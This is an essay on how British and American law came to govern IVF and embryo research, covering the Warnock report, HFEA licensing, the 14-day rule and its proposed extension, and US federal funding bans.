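The British Parliament came close to banning embryo research in 1985 but voted to allow it in 1990, and the records of the years between show how opinion affected the law. The Warnock committee published its report in July 1984. Most of the peers and MPs who spoke in the first debates on it that autumn opposed research on human embryos. On 5 December Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP, introduced a bill to forbid creating or using human embryos except to help an infertile woman become pregnant. On 15 February 1985 the Commons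 backed it by 238 to 66 at its second reading, the vote on a bill's general principle.

Powell did not object to IVF as a treatment. The Progress Educational Trust (PET), which grew out of the campaign against him, overstates the text of his bill when it says the bill would have made IVF itself illegal. But scientists did argue that treatment could not become safer or better without research.

Three Cambridge researchers, Peter Braude, Martin Johnson and Hester Pratt, had begun writing to MPs and newspapers before Powell's bill appeared, because much of their five-year programme would have become a crime. They joined forces with the Birth Control Campaign, a group experienced in lobbying Parliament. After the February defeat they pressed the Medical Research Council for help, and it assigned them a member of staff. In March the council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists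 set up a voluntary licensing authority to show MPs that somebody was supervising the work.

Parliament also received 13 petitions on 7 June, with 4,065 signatures in total. Hansard (1985) records one from 189 people, who feared that the bill would severely damage the treatment of infertile women. These petitions are weak evidence of public opinion. The bill failed that day because its supporters could not get more time for it. Braude's account in PET's *How did we get here* describes long speeches meant to keep it from a final vote. Three-quarters of the voting MPs had supported the bill in February, but a minority used parliamentary procedure to stop it.

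To prepare for the next bill, the campaigners founded Progress in November 1985. It won the support of charities for disabled people, including Mencap, and put more and more weight on inherited disease. Its January 1988 briefing to all MPs gave five lines to infertility treatment and 28 to preventing handicap. The campaigners had good reason to think this emphasis would work, because in April 1985 the polling company Marplan had found 32 per cent in favour of embryo research, but 51 per cent when it asked about research that would help eliminate genetic diseases.

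Powell made the researchers' argument easier because he approved of embryo testing and insisted that his bill would allow it. They replied that nobody could develop the test without the research he wanted to ban, and he challenged them to show which projects would suffer. Some of his allies disapproved of the testing. David Poole, who chaired an association of anti-abortion lawyers, told Powell that he could no longer support a bill under which doctors might discard embryos with genetic faults.

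The historians Theodosiou and Johnson believe that this challenge brought embryo testing forward. Edwards and a colleague had shown in 1968 that they could determine the sex of a rabbit embryo and still transfer it, but almost nobody pursued the idea in humans until 1986, when researchers held two meetings on it within five weeks. The embryologist Anne McLaren, who had sat on the Warnock committee, wrote a pessimistic review of the method in July 1984. By March 1985, a month after Powell's victory, she wrote in *Nature* that it was imminent. If Theodosiou and Johnson are right, the threat of a ban sped up a technology that the ban's sponsor liked.

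Their case rests heavily on timing, and Johnson was one of the original campaigners. Laboratory methods were also improving. Chemists could now copy tiny amounts of DNA many times over, although the first published version, in December 1985, still needed the equivalent of hundreds of cells, and single-cell results came only in 1988. Better IVF would have drawn some doctors to embryo testing even without Powell, but the sudden burst of activity is harder to explain without him.

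Robert Winston's team at Hammersmith Hospital in London announced the first pregnancies from tested embryos five days before the decisive vote. The team had treated five couples at risk of passing on diseases that affect boys, and had transferred only embryos it identified as female. Opponents tried to weaken the announcement's effect with a motion signed by nine MPs, House of Commons' *Human Fertilisation And Embryology Bill* (1990), which disputed press reports that a ban on research would end embryo testing.

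On 23 April 1990, MPs were free to vote by conscience on an amendment that would have banned embryo research. They defeated it by 366 to 195, according to *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote*, a record by the Christian Institute, a campaign group.

Winston thought the pregnancies had decisively altered opinion in Parliament, but the vote counts suggest a smaller shift. Between 1985 and 1990 the side that wanted a ban lost 43 votes, while the other side gained 300. Even if all 238 of Powell's supporters had switched sides, at least 62 of the winning votes would have come from members who had not voted in 1985. The real number was surely much larger, since many members had missed the earlier debate and others had entered Parliament at the 1987 general election. Ten of the eleven MPs who spoke for research in February 1985 had already used the argument about disease, and they lost heavily. By 1990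 they had a working example of the test and five years of lobbying behind them.

### Babies, patients and lobbies

A rival view is that a technology shapes public opinion once it works. Louise Brown's birth is the best case for this view, and the people around her took care over how she was presented. Doctors ran more than 60 tests on her in her first days. According to *A Baby Named Louise*, the newspaper group that bought the story would pay its full price only if she was not seriously malformed. When she was six weeks old, British television showed a documentary whose producer, interviewed in *Looking into the Test Tube* (Dow 2019), wanted to convince viewers that IVF was morally acceptable. *‘Now She’s Just an Ordinary Baby’* finds that the press wrote mostly about one couple's happiness rather than about laboratory technique and where it might lead.

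Brown has written that it is hard to tell what would have happened to IVF if she had been born with a disability. A majority of American women wanted IVF halted until they knew about the risk of birth defects, so one baby born with a defect might well have given them a political cause. Brown's healthy birth removed a reason for a ban, but it is unclear how many minds it changed, because no earlier poll had asked Gallup's question.

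Organised groups explain the outcome on embryo research better than average public opinion does. When Marplan asked a plainly worded question in 1985, only a third of the public was in favour, but Parliament allowed the research five years later. Average opinion may have shifted by then. But MPs heard from doctors, charities and families with inherited diseases on one side and from anti-abortion groups on the other, and each side could tell them which clause it wanted.

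### Which opinions became rules

Surrogacy was the easy case to regulate, and no medical research council stood to lose a programme over it. The Warnock report also dealt with agencies that charged for arranging surrogate mothers, and a clear consensus against them emerged early (Hansard, 1988). Parliament banned commercial agencies in 1985, within about a year of the report, and a speaker in Hansard (1990) remembered unanimous agreement.

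Legislating on embryo research took six years because both sides were organised and neither would give way. Hansard shows that by the time of the vote Parliament had only two options, to ban the research, which was then lawful under voluntary guidelines, or to permit it under a statutory licence. *The embryo as moral work object* calls the promise of a licensing authority crucial to the Act's passage, because it made scientists answerable to the public. Opponents of the research lost the vote but still influenced the law, since without their opposition researchers would have had little reason to accept licensing.

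Public opposition to human cloning was about as broad in the United States as in Britain, but it did not produce a national ban. In a survey of several countries in late 2002, 77 per cent of Americans and 79 per cent of Britons said governments should ban human cloning. Britain had made it a crime the year before, while Congress debated bans and passed none. Americans firmly opposed cloning babies, but their views were less settled on cloning embryos for research, which the same bills often covered. In spring 2002 one poll found 61 per cent against cloning embryos for medical research, and another found 68 per cent in favour when the question mentioned stem cells and life-threatening diseases. Each side could therefore cite a majority. The New Atlantis describes a 2006 Senate debate in which one senator cited the 72 per cent who supported stem cell research and another cited the large majority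 against all human cloning.

Women who wanted IVF prohibited until further testing made up 63 per cent of Harris's sample, but they got no rule. The same women overwhelmingly wanted the treatment for childless couples, and such couples were already asking for it. By May 1979 the Ethics Advisory Board expected clinics to open soon in America and abroad, although it still listed unanswered questions about the safety of the children.

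## Britain's licensing system and the 14-day rule

A research funder made the first official British decision about IVF, nearly twenty years before Parliament legislated. In February 1971 Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe applied to the Medical Research Council for long-term support for a programme called "Studies on Human Reproduction". Theodosiou and Johnson recount that the programme was meant to relieve infertility and eventually to prevent the birth of children with certain inherited disorders. The council refused on ethical grounds and, according to *Why the Medical Research Council refused Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe support*, kept to that policy throughout the 1970s. The researchers who reconstructed the decision told PET that it is easier to understand given the council's procedures and attitudes at the time.

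The refusal probably delayed Edwards and Steptoe, because the council was then the main British funder of medical research. Private money supported the work through to Louise Brown's birth in 1978. By refusing, the council also gave up the influence it would have had as a funder, such as the power to insist on more animal studies or on follow-up of the children.

### The Warnock committee

The government set up its committee of inquiry under Mary Warnock in July 1982, four years after the birth. The Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) lists sixteen members, including six doctors, three people who worked in the law, two social workers, a professor of theology and the chair of a Welsh health authority. Warnock ran a Cambridge college. Only one member, Anne McLaren, studied embryos for a living. The Science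 Museum's *How long should we grow human embryos in the lab* describes Warnock as "completely ignorant" of embryology and McLaren's help as crucial.

The committee took evidence from as many organisations as it could reach, though it regretted hearing from fewer minority groups than it wanted. Its members started from different moral positions, some putting the family and the interests of the child first and others the rights of the individual. They agreed to rest their recommendations on argument, but they didn't believe that adding up benefits and harms could show whether a procedure was right. They found that almost everyone who gave evidence wanted some limits, even if no two groups wanted the same ones.

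The committee avoided deciding whether an embryo is a person, the question that most divided its witnesses. It reasoned that the answer was partly a matter of fact and partly a moral judgement, so it asked how people ought to treat an embryo instead. Witnesses who could not agree on whether an embryo was a human being or a cluster of cells could still accept that, if research went ahead, somebody should supervise it.

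The report of July 1984 made 64 recommendations. The committee considered the most urgent by far to be a statutory licensing authority, independent of the government, the health service and research institutions. Its chair should be a lay person, since the committee did not see the authority's work as primarily medical or scientific. With a licence, clinics could continue to offer IVF and egg donation, and scientists could experiment on embryos for up to fourteen days. Unlicensed work on an embryo would be a crime. The committee held back elsewhere because it saw "real dangers in the law intervening too fast and too extensively" where the public had not reached a clear view.

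The Warnock committee did not reach a consensus on embryo research. Three members, the two social workers and a neurologist, opposed all of it. Four more accepted research on embryos left over from treatment but objected to creating embryos for the purpose. If everyone else agreed with the majority, as the published dissents imply, the committee voted nine to seven to allow embryos to be created for research, one of its central questions. Seven months after the report, the Commons gave its first backing to a bill that would have banned embryo research altogether. Baroness Harding told the Lords in January 2026 that Warnock had settled public opinion, but that describes the position some years after the report. The report did achieve agreement on a procedure, in which Parliament would set the outer limits and a licensing body would decide individual cases within them.

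Parliament took six years to put that procedure into law. In the meantime, researchers applied to a voluntary licensing authority set up in 1985 with help from the Medical Research Council, which had once been unwilling to fund IVF. The authority had no legal power, but it got scientists used to asking for permission before MPs voted for compulsory licences in 1990.

### How a licence works

The HFEA, which started work in 1991, cannot license some practices, however good a clinic's safety record. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act forbids keeping a human embryo alive in the laboratory past fourteen days. It also forbids changing the nuclear DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo that a clinic will use to start a pregnancy. Eggs and sperm for treatment must come from a person's ovaries or testes, which rules out any made in a laboratory from skin cells. Since the 2008 amendments, parents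 may not choose a child's sex for social reasons.

Other work with embryos outside the body needs a licence, whether the purpose is treatment, storage or research. The HFEA's *Modernising fertility law* (2023), which proposes reforms to the Act, describes the present system. A treatment licence can last up to five years. The HFEA usually grants four, because the Act requires it to inspect each clinic at least every two years and a four-year term keeps the number of inspections down. One named individual, the "Person Responsible", answers for everything the clinic does and cannot delegate that responsibility. When the licence runs out, the clinic must apply again and pass a renewal inspection. If inspectors find serious failings, the HFEA can add conditions to the licence, shorten it, suspend it or revoke it.

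The Warnock committee wanted each research licence to cover a single project and expire with it. An applicant would have to say how many embryos the project needed, how long each would live, and why animals or other material would not do. The law still requires patients who donate embryos to consent to a named project. This system let the HFEA license the Francis Crick Institute in London to use CRISPR on human embryos for research, although the Act forbids clinics to use it on embryos meant for implantation.

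Approval of a new technique depends on how far it departs from what the Act already allows. For a new laboratory process, such as a different way of handling embryos, the HFEA asks whether the process would make the cells clinically ineffective or harm the person who receives them. The test comes from a European directive on human tissue safety and fits fertility medicine poorly. For instance, it is unclear how the test applies to a process that does not affect the embryo but might affect the woman.

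Parliament must consent before a clinic can use a technique that the Act forbids. In 2008 it gave ministers the power to permit the treatment of mitochondrial disease through regulations, subject to approval by both Houses. Both Houses approved the regulations in 2015, and the HFEA then began to judge applications from individual patients. Ministers have no such power for germline editing, so a clinic could not apply to the HFEA to transfer an edited embryo unless Parliament changed the Act.

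### Growth, and who the licence misses

IVF grew under these rules from under 7,000 cycles in 1991 to about 70,000 thirty years later. The number of patients rose from just over 6,000 in 1991 to more than 52,000 in 2023, according to the HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for peers. About one British birth in 32 now follows IVF. The treatment also became available to people whom legislators hardly had in mind in 1990. The number of single patients rose from under 500 in 2000 to over 3,600 in 2023, and the number of female couples rose from 210 to over 2,500.

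A technology can evidently grow about tenfold while every clinic needs prior permission, which is some evidence that licensing doesn't have to stifle a technology. The uses that the Act forbids have stayed out of licensed practice. The Act has thus channelled the technology, but it contains little that could have slowed the permitted uses much, since it sets no quota on clinics or cycles. Price may well have held back more couples than the HFEA did. In 2023 the National Health Service paid for 24 per cent of cycles in England and 54 per cent in Scotland, and patients paid for most of the rest themselves.

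The same growth produced most of the complaints about the regulator. Warnock's committee expected the health service to provide enough IVF, according to *Finance and fertility forty years after Warnock* (2025), but the field has become one of the most privatised in medicine. Private equity firms buy clinics and seek returns by expanding, cutting costs and selling more. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Hansard, 2026), Lord Winston said that clinics sell for several hundred million pounds although their equipment is worth perhaps £15 million.

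Parliament wrote the Act to protect embryos and gave the HFEA few tools for protecting customers. Clinics sell "add-ons", extra treatments that often lack good evidence, and the HFEA can rate them but cannot stop the sales. It also cannot fine clinics. Its main sanction is to suspend or remove a clinic's licence, which interrupts treatment for the patients it wants to protect, so the threat must be hard to carry out. The HFEA has greatly reduced multiple births by working with clinics and professional bodies, but it has no direct power over the few clinics whose rates stay high.

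Licensing also covers only what happens on licensed premises. Apricity, which advertised itself as Britain's top virtual IVF clinic, arranged appointments and advice online and sent patients to licensed clinics for the procedures. A few days before Christmas 2024, it emailed its customers to say that it would close on 1 January. Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge described one couple who were waiting for an embryo transfer at the time and did not know what would happen to their embryo. The HFEA could do nothing for them, because Apricity had never needed a licence. According to the HFEA, some online firms list an "HFEA regulatory fee" in their prices although the authority does not regulate them.

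Lord Winston, whose team announced the first pregnancies from tested embryos in 1990, went further than the reformers. He called the HFEA "no longer fit for purpose" and asked why one small treatment should have its own regulator. He said inspectors praised his laboratory one year and a different group gave it a terrible review the next, though nothing had changed. His colleague Kate Hardy gave up embryo research as a result. In his experience, doctors abroad laugh at the British system, but Baroness Deech, a former HFEA chair, had found on her travels that other countries admired and copied it.

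Neither the HFEA nor Winston is neutral. The HFEA recorded incidents in fewer than 1 per cent of more than 100,000 cycles of treatment, storage or donation in 2024–25. This suggests that licensed clinics are safe, but it does not measure whether inspectors are inconsistent, which is Winston's complaint. His story is also the clearest example in the debate of licensing unintentionally slowing research.

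### Why fourteen days

The 14-day rule is the best-known limit in the Act. In explaining it, the Warnock committee wrote that an embryo develops continuously and that no one stage is more important than another, so biology alone could not determine a limit. But the committee held that "some precise decision must be taken" to calm public anxiety.

Witnesses had proposed several developmental stages as the limit for embryo research. An embryo begins to implant in the womb about six days after fertilisation and finishes between days 11 and 13. The primitive streak, a heap of cells that is the first recognisable feature of the embryo proper, appears on day 14 or 15. After that the embryo can no longer split into identical twins. The beginnings of the nervous system follow within days, and the folds that will form the spinal cord start to close on about day 22 or 23.

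| Proposed limit | Supporters in 1984 | Event that it marks |
|---|---|---|
| About day 6 | Some groups | Start of implantation |
| Days 11 to 13 | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians | End of implantation |
| Day 14 | British Medical Association | – |
| Day 17 | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists | Early neural development |
| A few days before day 22 or 23 | Those for whom only pain mattered | First signs of a central nervous system |
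| A few days before a later, unknown day | Those for whom only pain mattered | First activity of the central nervous system |

The committee chose fourteen days because most authorities put the appearance of the primitive streak, which marks the start of "individual development", at about day fifteen. Before then, an embryo can still become two people, so it is hard to describe as one. The limit also satisfied those who wanted research to end with implantation, and it fell well before an embryo could possibly feel pain. Prospect's *Should the 14 day limit on embryo research be extended* reports the sociologist Sarah Franklin's view that the limit was English pragmatism, a compromise between partly conflicting lines of reasoning.

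Warnock later gave a plainer reason for choosing a number. If the law had named a stage of development instead, she wrote for PET, a scientist accused of keeping an embryo too long could answer that it was developing unusually slowly, and every case would need its own expert investigation. "But everyone can count up to 14," and an inspector can check the records. She accepted that critics who called the limit arbitrary were partly right. In an interview quoted by BioEdge, a bioethics news site, she called the definite number of days "the only reason it managed to get through Parliament".

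The Act limits how long an embryo may be kept by both its stage of development and its age in days. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, nobody may keep an embryo after the primitive streak appears, and the law treats the streak as having appeared by the end of the fourteenth day at the latest. An embryo that develops quickly therefore reaches the limit sooner, but one that develops slowly gets no extra time.

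If a laboratory's records show that it fertilised an egg on 1 March and still had the embryo in culture on 20 March, an inspector can tell that it broke the law without consulting an embryologist. A limit set at the point when pain first becomes possible would have had a stronger moral justification, but nobody in 1984 knew when that was.

### When scientists reached the limit

For most of the 14-day rule's history, nobody could keep a human embryo alive outside the body long enough to break it. *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* (Greely, 2022) puts the longest possible survival at about seven days, half of what the law allowed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Anna Smajdor, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, agrees with the sceptics that the rule therefore restricted hardly anyone. She says scientists began to ask for a longer limit once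 it looked possible to keep embryos alive beyond fourteen days. She wonders whether the rule was ever a moral constraint, or just a signal to the public that some things were off limits.

The sceptics' point held until May 2016, when two teams, one led by Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz at Cambridge and the other by Ali Brivanlou at the Rockefeller University in New York, reported that they had grown human embryos for up to 13 days. Both teams ended their experiments to stay within the 14-day limit, although a few more days would have given them the first direct view of a human embryo laying down its basic body plan. Exceeding the limit would have been a crime in Cambridge, but the United States has no federal law on it, and the New York team was following professional guidelines.

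Nobody knows how much longer the embryos would have lived, because nobody grew them further. In a dish, without a womb, they might have failed within a day or two. But in 2019, teams in China reported in *Science* that they had kept monkey embryos alive to about day 20, which makes it less likely that the human embryos would have died so soon. In a briefing on reforming the Act, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics writes that laboratories now destroy embryos at fourteen days because the law requires it, even though they have the technique to grow them for longer.

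Karpf and the sceptics disagree about whether people with the skill and the wish to do something forbidden have ever held back because of a rule. These scientists did, though they gave up fairly little. They lost knowledge and perhaps a famous paper, but no patient was waiting for the result and no company had a product that depended on it. Few laboratories can do such work, and in Britain each of them needs a licence, keeps dated records and expects inspections.

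Scientists can also study the same period using stem cell-based embryo models, which are clusters grown from human stem cells to imitate an early embryo. These models are not embryos in the legal sense. Because no sperm has fertilised an egg, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics considers them outside the Act's system of control, and the 14-day limit does not apply. In 2024 the Progress Educational Trust and a Cambridge research network published a voluntary code for the work.

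The council wants the Act to say that an embryo model is not an embryo, and to ban placing one in a womb. It warns against treating the models as embryos, because a legal interpretation that did so in Australia almost halted the research there. The models can't entirely replace embryos because, as the HFEA notes, scientists still need real ones for comparison. But each improvement in the models weakens the 14-day rule a little, without anyone breaking it.

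### Changing the number

Smajdor is right that the pressure for a new limit began when the old one started to constrain research. The Progress Educational Trust's *The 14 day rule for human embryonic research in the UK* records that, after the experiments of 2016, commentators asked whether scientists should go further to learn about miscarriage and infertility or to produce better stem cells. Days 14 to 28 became known as the "black box" of human development, a phrase the Trust's *The 14 day limit should be extended to 28 days* uses in arguing for research on this period. Researchers can learn a good deal about later stages from miscarriages and abortions, but these very rarely yield tissue from the first weeks. Greely would therefore set the limit at four or five weeks after fertilisation, when researchers need embryos less because other material becomes easier to obtain.

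Other supporters of a 28-day limit base their case on moral status. According to one paper that BioEdge quotes, there is no compelling moral argument against the extension, because an embryo of 28 days cannot feel pain and society already lets scientists destroy younger ones. Warnock thought the limit should stay at 14 days. The Bishop of Chelmsford agrees, and told the Lords in June 2026 that individuation matters to moral status. She has three children after several cycles of IVF, and said that limits had tempered her desperation during treatment.

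In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, the main professional body in the field, removed the 14-day limit from its guidelines' list of prohibited research and recommended no new limit. Instead, scientists who want to go past 14 days should persuade reviewers case by case, after extensive public discussion. The change did not affect British law, but it removed the limit at which the New York team had stopped in 2016. The profession gave up its fixed limit within five years of scientists reaching it, while Britain's statutory limit has remained in place for more than ten years since that point.

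In 2023 the HFEA wrote that science could move beyond fourteen days, with potentially significant benefits, but that the Act should still contain a clear time limit. It did not propose a new figure, but asked Parliament for a way to change the limit by regulations, modelled on the 2008 power that led to mitochondrial donation, so that ministers would not have to reopen the whole Act.

The public seems to think much the same. *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* describes a dialogue organised by the Nuffield Council and Sciencewise, a programme that runs public discussions of science policy. The dialogue included conversations with 129 people from 21 groups that policymakers seldom hear from. Around 100 others, chosen to resemble the British population, met six times in February and March 2026 and heard from specialists in science, ethics, law and faith. The organisers did not ask them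 to vote. Most wanted a fixed legal limit but disagreed about where it should fall, and they regarded the ability to feel pain as a line that research must not cross.

On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics published the conclusions of its review, recommending a maximum of 30 days. That would let scientists watch the closing of the neural tube, which later becomes the brain and spinal cord, and see the first organs form. Researchers who wanted to go past day 14 would have to justify a shorter limit for their own project, which the HFEA would write into the licence. For example, a team that needed 19 days would be licensed for 19 and would breach its licence on day 20. Like Warnock's rule, the proposal sets a limit that can be counted in days, but it adds the case-by-case judgement that the stem cell scientists prefer.

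The proposed 28-day limit owes more to the council's working group than to the public, since the participants' principles would fit 14 days as well as 30. It is also later than any limit that witnesses in 1984 could date. The latest of those fell a few days before the neural tube began to close, to ensure that no embryo could feel anything. Witnesses concerned only with pain also suggested a limit at the point where the nervous system starts to work. Most people placed that point considerably later in pregnancy, but nobody could date it. Supporters of a later limit can reply that the neural tube closes long before an embryo could feel pain, and according to Prospect, embryos still cannot feel anything at 28 days. Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute welcomed the recommendation. Norah Fogarty of King's College London argued that the public supports research into miscarriage and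 congenital conditions, and that scientists must study the stages at which they arise. Smajdor answered that the public had heard about these benefits from the scientists, who stand to gain most directly if the limit moves.

Any change needs legislation, and governments have been slow to offer it. Parliament has amended the 1990 Act by statute only once, in 2008. The HFEA began publicly discussing concrete reforms in 2020 and published its proposals in 2023. In June 2025 ministers promised to decide what to do "at the earliest opportunity", but seven months later they had not done so. Baroness Blake of Leeds told the Lords in June 2026 that there was no time for reform in the current parliamentary session. Baroness Deech wanted a select committee and a draft bill immediately, and suggested that a power to extend the 14-day limit by regulations could come earlier. The minister agreed to consider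 a committee among other options.

The delay prolongs a gap in protection for customers of online clinics, which several speakers in the debate deplored. But it also leaves the 14-day limit on embryo research in force, whatever ministers think of it, so keeping an embryo alive to day 15 remains a crime in Britain until Parliament finds time to change the rule.

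## The United States: withheld funding and professional guidelines

The United States has never had a licensing body for fertility medicine. For most of the past fifty years, the federal government's main decision about human embryos was to refuse to fund research on them, and it left how clinics operated largely to the guidelines of professional societies. The American record therefore shows what withholding funding and relying on self-regulation can do without a regulator.

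### A board that never approved a grant

The funding halt began as a requirement for review. In August 1975 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which included the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, ruled that it would not fund any project involving human IVF until an ethics board had advised on it. Officials had given IVF little thought. The drafts behind the rule dealt mostly with fetuses, pregnant women and children, because fetal research was the controversy of the day and few people expected a successful embryo transfer soon. The department then took two years to appoint the board, so no IVF project could get federal money until September 1977. The Ethics Advisory Board later called this a de facto moratorium.

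The application that reached the board came from Vanderbilt University in Tennessee. Scientific reviewers had already approved it, and in May 1978 the board agreed to consider it. Louise Brown was born two months later, and the department's secretary asked the board to examine IVF in general. The board held eleven public hearings around the country and received more than 2,000 letters and statements.

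In May 1979 the board concluded that IVF research was ethically acceptable under certain conditions. The research had to aim mainly at finding out whether embryo transfer was safe and effective, the donors of eggs and sperm had to consent to that particular use, and only married couples could take part in transfers. Researchers could not keep an embryo alive for more than 14 days, the same limit that Warnock's committee made famous five years later. The board said that federal funding would be ethically acceptable but left it to others to decide whether to provide any. It sent the Vanderbilt application back to the NIH for reconsideration.

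According to the Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that works on reproductive health, the board was gone by 1980 and had not approved any applications. The rule requiring its approval stayed in force, so the government could not fund IVF research until Congress changed the law in 1993. Congress had not voted for the halt, and the one official body that had examined the question had found no ethical reason for it.

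President Clinton's administration offered to fund some embryo research, but not the creation of embryos for research. In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress added a stricter rule, the Dickey-Wicker amendment, to the health budget. Kearl's *Dickey-Wicker Amendment, 1996* reproduces the text, which forbids spending on the creation of human embryos for research. It also forbids spending on research that destroys or discards embryos, or that knowingly exposes them to more risk than the law allows for a fetus in the womb. Ordinary IVF produces more embryos than doctors transfer, so the amendment ruled out federal funding for most research on improving it.

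The amendment applies only to the budget that contains it, so it lapses unless Congress renews it every year. Congress has included it in every health budget since fiscal year 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*. For 2026, the president's request and the bills in both chambers all kept it. It has lasted thirty years under presidents and majorities of both parties, probably because few members want the vote on embryos that removing it would force.

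### What the missing money slowed

Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research* reported in 1979 that American experiments had "virtually ceased" without federal grants, and that Louise Brown could not have been born in the United States. The second claim soon looked too strong, because a privately funded clinic in Norfolk, Virginia, delivered the first American IVF baby in December 1981, about three and a half years after Brown's birth in Britain. The lack of grants can hardly have delayed treatment by more than that, and the delay may have been shorter, because Edwards and Steptoe had also worked without support from Britain's main public funder.

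Clinics then spread quickly, funded by patients. *Expected advances in human fertility treatments and their likely translational consequences* describes American IVF as developing successfully with no government contribution and, until 2001, almost no federal requirements beyond annual reports to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). About one in 40 American births now follows IVF, compared with one in 32 in Britain. Much higher American prices explain that difference better than the old funding halt does.

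Withholding funding hurt research more than treatment, because couples will pay for a chance of a child but not for a ten-year study of other people's children. In 1979 the board had very little evidence. Edwards and Steptoe had attempted 32 transfers and reported four pregnancies, two of which had ended in miscarriage. Only three published studies had fertilised the eggs of another primate in the laboratory, all using squirrel monkeys. Farmers had bred thousands of apparently normal calves by moving embryos between cows, but nobody had done a carefully controlled study of them.

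The board asked for controlled animal studies, including work on primates that could detect subtle effects on the brain. It also wanted the NIH to collect results from clinics throughout the world and suggest a common set of observations for doctors to record. It warned that clinics would otherwise go ahead "sometimes without benefit of research design or experimental controls", and they largely did. Congress did not require clinics to report their success rates until 1992, and the first national figures covered treatment in 1995, sixteen years after the board had asked for data. Those figures mostly concerned pregnancies and births rather than the children's later health. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, reported that gaps in basic reproductive biology, due partly to the lack of federal money, were limiting clinical practice. Scientists have an interest in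 saying so, but the board had expected much the same and was not asking for grants.

The halt also reduced the government's influence. A federal grant would have come with the board's conditions on consent, safety and the age of embryos, which did not bind private clinics. The board had argued that federal involvement could shape the use of IVF "through regulation and by example", and Britain's Medical Research Council gave up a similar chance when it refused to fund Edwards and Steptoe. For privately funded work on embryos, American scientists still rely largely on professional rules. *Revisiting selected ethical aspects of current clinical in vitro fertilization (IVF) practice* lists those of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), which require approval by an institution's review board and the use of the fewest embryos that will answer the research question.

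Opponents of embryo research need not see this as a failure. Snead and Kheriaty (2026), in a comment to the NIH on stem cells, describe the public controversy as one about whether taxpayers should support work that destroys embryos. Voters who object mainly to paying for that work have got nearly everything they asked for, however many embryos private clinics create. But the treatment spread while the evidence lagged, which is the opposite of what voters who wanted the technology to wait for evidence had hoped for.

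A federal agency stopped one fertility treatment by requiring clinics to seek approval for it. In the late 1990s some clinics injected material from young donors' eggs into the eggs of older women, hoping to improve their chances of pregnancy. In 2001 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, claimed authority over such procedures and required clinics to apply as if they were testing a new drug. *Expected advances* criticizes this requirement for instantly making the research unaffordable for IVF centres. Twenty-five years without grants had not had this effect, because the clinics had the patients and the technique. Congress later used another budget rider to close the approval route for modified embryos altogether.

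### The 2001 limits on stem cell funding

Nobody knows how much IVF research there would have been with federal grants, so the best measurement of a funding restriction comes from the neighbouring field of embryonic stem cell research. These cells are taken from embryos a few days old and can turn into any type of cell in the body, which makes them useful for studying disease and perhaps for repairing tissue. James Thomson, of the University of Wisconsin, first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. He used money from a biotechnology company, Geron, because the legality of federal support was doubtful at best.

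The following year a government lawyer concluded that stem cells are not embryos, so the Dickey-Wicker amendment did not forbid research on cells that others had already extracted with private money. The memo, which The New Atlantis describes, allowed the NIH to invite applications in 2000, but George W. Bush's administration froze the applications after he won the presidency. In August 2001 Bush announced a compromise that surprised both sides. Scientists could use federal money to study existing stem cell lines, but not to create new ones or study any created later. Private donors and state governments could fund any research they chose.

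Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, tried to measure how much research the United States lost. They counted the papers that cited, each year, any of 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells that the NIH had listed in 2001, and separated those with a lead contact in the United States from those with one abroad. The counts are a rough measure of how much work built on the original discoveries.

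A fall in the American share of stem cell papers would not by itself have shown that the restrictions were the cause, because science was growing faster in other countries anyway. The study therefore did the same count for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. American laboratories had also pioneered that field, and it took off in the same year, but politicians had not restricted it. If RNA interference papers stayed evenly split at 100 American and 100 foreign a year, while stem cell papers went from an even split to 60 American and 100 foreign, the comparison would put the American shortfall at 40 per cent.

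The actual shortfall was about that size. Over the whole period, American output was 35 to 40 per cent below what the comparison predicted, with most of the loss in the first three years. The gap was nearly 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003 and about 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

The recovery was uneven. Researchers at the top 25 American universities lost about a third of their expected output but had nearly caught up after 2003. Those at other American institutions lost 46 per cent and had not fully recovered when the data ended. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped in 2001 but not afterwards, which suggests that some scientists did the restricted part of the work in countries that allowed it.

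Rich universities had other sources of money. In March 2004 the Harvard biologist Douglas Melton announced 17 new stem cell lines, made with private funds and free to other scientists. According to Relias Media's *Federal ethics council releases report on ART*, the same number were then available for federally funded work. Harvard's stem cell institute, founded that year, had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. It kept this research in separate laboratories to avoid using federally funded equipment on ineligible cells. States such as California also promised money, but the first state grants, in New Jersey, came only in December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

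There are reasons to read the numbers cautiously. The gap was already 51 per cent in 2001, although papers published that year had mostly begun before the August announcement. Furman and colleagues attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the election. That is plausible, but it would mean the fall reflects fear of a restriction as much as the restriction itself. The results held up when they compared stem cell papers with ordinary articles from the same journals. When they compared them with research on animal and adult stem cells, the results were much weaker, and only the gap of 2002 and 2003 remained. They think scientists had moved from human embryos to these permitted fields, in which case some of the work was redirected rather than lost. Because the method compares Americans with foreigners, it also cannot show how far the whole field fell behind.

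The evidence partly supports Karpf's claim that the growth of a science depends largely on public money. Private money did replace federal money, but it took about three years to arrive and went to the most famous universities. The field was also small enough for a few rich donors to match federal spending, which was about 24 million dollars on human embryonic stem cells in 2005. Furman and colleagues doubt that donors could do the same in larger fields.

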